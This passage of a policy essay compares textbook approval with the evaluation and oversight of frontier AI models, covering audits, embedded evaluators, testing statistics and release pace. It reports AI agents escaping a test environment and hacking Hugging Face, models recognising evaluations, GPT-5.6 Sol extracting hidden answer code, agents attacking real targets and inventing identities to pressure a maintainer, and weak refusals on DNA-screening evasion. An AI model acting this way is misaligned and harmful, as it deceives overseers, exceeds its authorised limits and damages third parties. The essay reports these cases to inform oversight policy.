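These sums leave out some of the losses a company would fear. A state may find several violations, customers may leave, and the Commission can take a model off the market, which could cost far more than the fine. But authorities seldom impose the maximum fine. None of these laws sets a rate of one check in twelve, so the comparison shows only how weak the fines would be under such a system.

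More checking would probably work better than larger fines. Textbook authorities receive hundreds of books, but only a few companies develop frontier models, so an authority with enough staff could check every safety report. Even if it caught only half of the false ones, a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter false reporting. Very large fines would also lead companies to declare as little as they can, for fear of paying 23 times their gain for an honest mistake.

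### Auditing what developers claim

Recent proposals for independent AI audits also start from the company's own statements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and then report publicly. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, based many of its principles on auditing in other industries. The method gives an auditor a definite question, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model. But a developer can choose modest claims that are easy to prove. Textbook authorities avoid this by writing the declaration themselves, and an AI authority could likewise list the claims that every developer must make.

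Textbook examiners can mostly ignore how a publisher works, because the whole product is in front of them. An AI model may be safe only as long as the company keeps watching how people use it, so audits could also examine the company's practices. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few existing methods cover both how a company builds and uses a system and the system's results. They also found little evidence that the methods worked in practice, so they designed a prototype and began testing it.

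Developers want more discretion over audits than Apollo would give them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate". That leaves companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate, and those with something to hide have the most reason to decide against one.

Governments are trying to make the examiners' work more uniform. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US, British, Japanese and EU authorities, issued guidance for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Shared methods would make it easier to compare two audits of the same model, but they could also make every auditor miss the same things.

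### Expiry dates and reported changes

An expiry date would have made Texas look again at its 2014 social studies books long before 2029. For AI, even Brandenburg's five-year term would be far too long, since companies update their models several times a year.

Even an unchanged model needs retesting, because attackers may learn a new way past its safeguards. Most of the AI regimes have no approval that could expire, but an examiner's findings still can. A report might state which version the examiners tested and stop counting as current evidence after six months. Users would not suddenly lose a service they relied on, as they might if an approval expired. However, examiners would have to retest constantly, and if overworked, they may start renewing results with little new testing.

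A duty to report changes stops a company from quietly replacing what the examiners tested. But Texas also requires board consent for every change, which held up the Bluebonnet corrections. That rule would do more harm in AI, where a delay in fixing a security flaw could be dangerous. Developers could instead make urgent repairs at once and report them afterwards, and wait for examiners only before a change that adds abilities or weakens safeguards. Developers would have to judge which changes those are, so the authority would need to check some of the updates they classed as minor.

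Reporting may also need to start well before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a financial interest because it sells such evaluations, but the timing supports its argument.

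### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Texas's three-year bar on examiners who had worked for a publisher guarded against an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

A three-year bar would exclude many qualified examiners in AI safety, where a few hundred people may have the right skills and many of them move between developers and the groups that examine their models. Two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had made such moves. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's institute before returning to OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo. There is no sign that either acted improperly as an examiner. But an examiner who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now, and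 the Texas rule would not address this because it covers only past jobs. A short ban on joining a company after examining its models would help, especially if the authority paid examiners enough to accept it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Textbook rules limit contact between publishers and examiners because an examiner can judge a book without talking to anyone, but an evaluator investigating an AI company has to talk to its staff. Tomek Korbak, the third researcher OpenAI dismissed, did much of that talking as the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

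OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) about this pattern but did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the incident. In a public statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

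Korbak says the company told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

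The letter also says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. The three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to restrict auditors.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing more confidential information, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. Better rules would have helped either way. If OpenAI and METR had agreed in writing what staff could share and through which channel, OpenAI could now point to the rule Korbak broke, or he could show that he had followed it. A government that relies on outside evaluators could require such an agreement and protect employees who follow it. It would still have to let companies discipline people who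 leak real secrets, or companies would let evaluators see very little.

### What access did the evaluators get?

OpenAI kept working with METR. On 16 November it named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its first "embedded" assessors, who work inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

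Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This is a serious limit because an employee with a complaint about a safety test may not want the employer to know. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the groups credible and welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

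The access is still much greater than an examiner gets with only a finished model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. Transluce's staff were due to start six weeks of work in early December, with access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses and to the reasoning that models write before they answer.

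OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce further access. It may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and it does not let Transluce publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. In return, Transluce may tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

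## Where does the comparison break down?

An AI model is much harder to check than a book, even for an evaluator with full access to the company's models and staff. Some of the difficulties have partial remedies, but a few have no remedy.

### Three million tests without a failure

A model writes a new answer to each request, so examiners cannot read all its output the way a board reads a whole textbook, and they have to judge the model from a sample of its answers.

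Suppose they put *n* requests to a model, chosen at random from those that users will make, and find no failures. If the model's real failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the examiners need this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When *p* is small, *n* must be at least about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, examiners therefore need about three million independent tests without a failure. A person who took a minute to check each answer would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Even at one failure in a million, a service that handled a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

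Real tests can be much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a simulation based on 54,218 past tasks from the company's internal use of its coding tool. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of them, or about one in 1,600. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags on the same tasks. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, reserved for actions that are part of a wider harmful plan. By the rule of three, that result shows only that such actions occur in fewer than about one task in 18,000. Even this assumes that the monitor misses no such actions and that future tasks resemble the old ones.

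The rule also assumes that requests arrive at random, but attackers choose theirs. If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Examiners need far fewer tests to show that a model has a dangerous ability, since a few successful break-ins prove that it can break into a network. They can also test more efficiently with a tool published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. MEXT's draft rules for Japanese textbooks avoid the sampling problem by excluding any output that the publisher cannot explain, but a general rule like that would exclude every chatbot.

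Monitoring after release is the best response to rare failures. A service that receives a billion requests a day gets three million in just over four minutes, so a company can measure failures that no test before release would find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors all external use in which GPT-6 Astra works with tools. But monitoring may find a failure only after it has hurt somebody, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

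### Models that recognise a test

A textbook contains the same words whether an examiner or a pupil opens it, but a model may behave differently when something in a request suggests that it is being tested. Similarly, a teacher may give a better lesson when an inspector is in the room.

Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the results in its system card. In one test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of samples, Astra's written reasoning showed that it recognised it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. Astra's share rose to 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo concluded that, because Astra recognised evaluations so often and the testing was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour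 were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

The problem of models recognising tests seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. He expects future versions will always recognise them unless the company changes course. Two releases are little evidence for that forecast, though Apollo's comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests the same trend.

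Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the test would exaggerate the danger. But AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task. A model that makes this mistake could do serious damage.

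More realistic tests help. OpenAI built its simulation from real tasks, then asked another model to pick the genuine record from each pair of real and simulated ones. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised the test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such signs. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

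A model can also cheat during its examination, which a textbook cannot do, though the book's publisher may mislead the examiner. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts.

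### Published criteria and secret questions

Textbook boards can publish their criteria because a publisher that writes to a curriculum standard usually covers the curriculum. Writing to a criterion can also make a book worse, as happened with readability formulas. Publishing the questions in an AI test is riskier. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling them, and the examiners learn little about how it would handle a new problem.

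OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected the results, so it also built a version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026. OpenAI did not show that Astra had learned any answers in training, but the perfect score could not rule this out. The new version will also become outdated, because developers will train later models on data that may describe those flaws too.

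Secrecy protects a test but makes the examiner harder to hold to account. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's public summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, but readers still cannot tell whether OpenAI had anything removed. A textbook publisher may dispute an examiner's report but has no right to approve its wording under the procedures in Texas, Japan and Bavaria.

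School examinations offer a partial solution. Examiners keep the questions secret until pupils have answered them and often publish them afterwards. AI evaluators could publish what a test measures, how they score it and the questions they have retired. Questions about making weapons would have to stay secret even after they were retired.

Evaluators can already disclose a good deal about their methods. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, published a summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that links to a full technical report with the methods, results and limitations. It also compared its work with a published standard for transparent assessments. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of how it tested them.

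### Seventy-five days between flagships

AI models are replaced much faster than textbooks. Japanese elementary schools normally keep a textbook for four years, and Texas will have used its 2014 social studies books for about fifteen. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had a new flagship by 17 November, 75 days later, when it published *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It released other models and updates in between. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two cheaper models in September, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, covers an update to both. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October, and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, on 30 October.

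SecureBio had 18 days to assess GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas a Bavarian teacher had six weeks to report on one schoolbook. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI supplied updated versions a week before the assessment ended.

AI models' abilities also change quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the hacking tasks models could reliably complete were doubling in length every 4.7 months. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take. At that pace, tasks would become nearly six times longer in the year between a Japanese textbook's authorization and its first use in class. Newer models have since outpaced the estimate.

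A product can also change without a new model. A company can update the model, connect it to new tools or change the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card for "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. An agent carries out a task over many steps, so a product like this can do things that an ordinary chat with the same model cannot. Examiners who tested only the chat would have missed part of the risk.

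Instructions can matter just as much. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. When AISI made the ban more explicit, the number fell to 2 of 500. Two companies could therefore build products on the same approved model that behave very differently.

SecureBio found a similar difference between versions of GPT-6.2 Astra when it asked them for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas previous models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with all their safeguards on had always refused, so the fault may never have put the public at risk.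 But the model's own refusals would matter if the filters failed or if OpenAI switched them off for trusted customers.

This review was fast and useful. It also suggests how an authority could handle frequent releases, since SecureBio repeated the same tests on each new version and could see what had got worse. Bavaria saved time on revised textbooks by asking publishers to list only what they had changed. A list like that would be less reliable for AI, because a developer may not know that training a model to do one thing has weakened its refusals elsewhere.

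### Harm before release

Review before public release can come too late for an AI model. A textbook manuscript misinforms no pupils while it sits in a publisher's office, but a developer usually gives a new model to its own staff before the public gets it, and the model may already be able to run programs and use the internet. OpenAI has disclosed one such case, the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken out of their constraints during hacking tests and hacked other systems.

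Testing an AI model can itself cause harm. On 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

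Strictly speaking, no agent escaped on that occasion. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities, which was common practice. By the start of October, AISI had tightened its security and described the work that remained. More isolation makes a test safer but less realistic, and may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

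OpenAI also changed its practice after the Hugging Face attack. A new model must now pass behavioural tests before staff can use it, and only some staff get access at first. The company encrypts saved copies of its most capable models, and its monitoring system can alert people who can stop a task. It paused work that did not meet these rules. These checks are the best answer to the problem of internal use, but OpenAI wrote them and decides whether a model passes.

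OpenAI also built a test modelled on the attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI. But a developer can fix the failure it knows about and leave a similar one in place. In exercises that recreated a different kind of incident, AISI found that Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet. AISI also reported that Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

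### Copies that nobody can recall

Texas could replace faulty Bluebonnet books, and Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 because it ran on computers the company controlled. Neither remedy works once a developer has published a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone can download them, run the model privately and pass on copies. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it.

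Monitoring after release helps with most other kinds of model, but not with those whose weights are published. Examiners should test an open-weight model as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards removed, because they will not last. A developer could also offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, so that it could still withdraw the model if users found a danger the examiners had missed.

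The case for refusing to release a model depends partly on what people can already download. If an equally capable model is freely available, withholding another prevents little harm and denies researchers and small companies a useful tool. But if the model would be the first with its capabilities, a mistaken release could be permanent. Approving a bad textbook doesn't carry that risk, because the copies eventually wear out.

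### A test that lasted one use

Many teachers know enough to notice a wrong answer in a textbook, but to test a frontier model's hacking ability, AISI had to build a company network worth attacking. It spent five months on the network, called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier practice networks, Zero Energy had no planted weak point for models to find, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026).

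*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in the summer, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

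In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI exercise, a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for it, and the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Within eight months, models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to always beating one that specialists had tried to secure. AISI now needs a harder network to tell the best models apart, whereas a rubric for judging algebra books remains useful when publishers improve.

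There are reasons for some caution about the December result. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help, and no defenders were watching the network. AISI also disclosed that an error in its setup had given the models extra access at the start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error alone cannot explain why the two newer models succeeded, but it may have made their attacks faster or easier. Repeating some runs without the extra access would show how much it mattered.

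The error got through even though AISI had already studied more than 30 frontier systems and outside specialists had helped with this test. OpenAI had to correct some of its published health scores for GPT-6 Astra after finding a similar setup fault. Anyone with the book can point out a textbook examiner's mistake, but few people can inspect a secure test network, so the public usually depends on AI examiners to report their own errors, as AISI did here. An authority could reduce that dependence by having a second team check the setup before the test starts.

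### Purchase or permission

Refusing a textbook also differs in law from blocking the release of an AI model. A publisher can still sell a refused textbook to everyone else, and in *Chiras v. Miller* the court treated the choice of schoolbooks as the state's own speech. That reasoning offers little support to a government that stops a company from selling a model to private customers, because the government is not choosing its own teaching materials.

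China's regulator can block a chatbot's launch, but the American examiners cannot, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that CAISI lacks permanent legal standing. However, the export controls on Anthropic's models had an effect similar to blocking a launch, since even American customers lost a service they had been free to buy.

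Refusing to approve an AI model can affect so many people that a government should need stronger evidence to do it than a school board needs to reject a textbook. But a rule that favoured the developer in every doubtful case would fail to account for the people a dangerous model could hurt.

Staged access offers an option between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. A developer can first give the model to selected organizations, watch how they use it and widen access later, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. It can also limit some abilities to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6, its life-science model. Staged access would let hospitals and laboratories benefit from a model while examiners continued to review it, but somebody would still have to decide fairly who gets access.

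Governments could copy textbook adoption almost directly for the AI they buy themselves. An education ministry could list the tutoring software its schools may buy without restricting other buyers, and a company whose product was rejected could improve it and apply again. Such a list would help keep inaccurate or unsuitable products out of schools. It would do little about a model that helps criminals break into computers, because criminals do not buy through the ministry.

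A ban on sale would leave another gap. A refused textbook has no readers in the schools it was written for, but a developer could keep using a refused model internally, perhaps to build its successor. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. To close this gap, a law would have to regulate a developer's internal use of a model as well as its sale.
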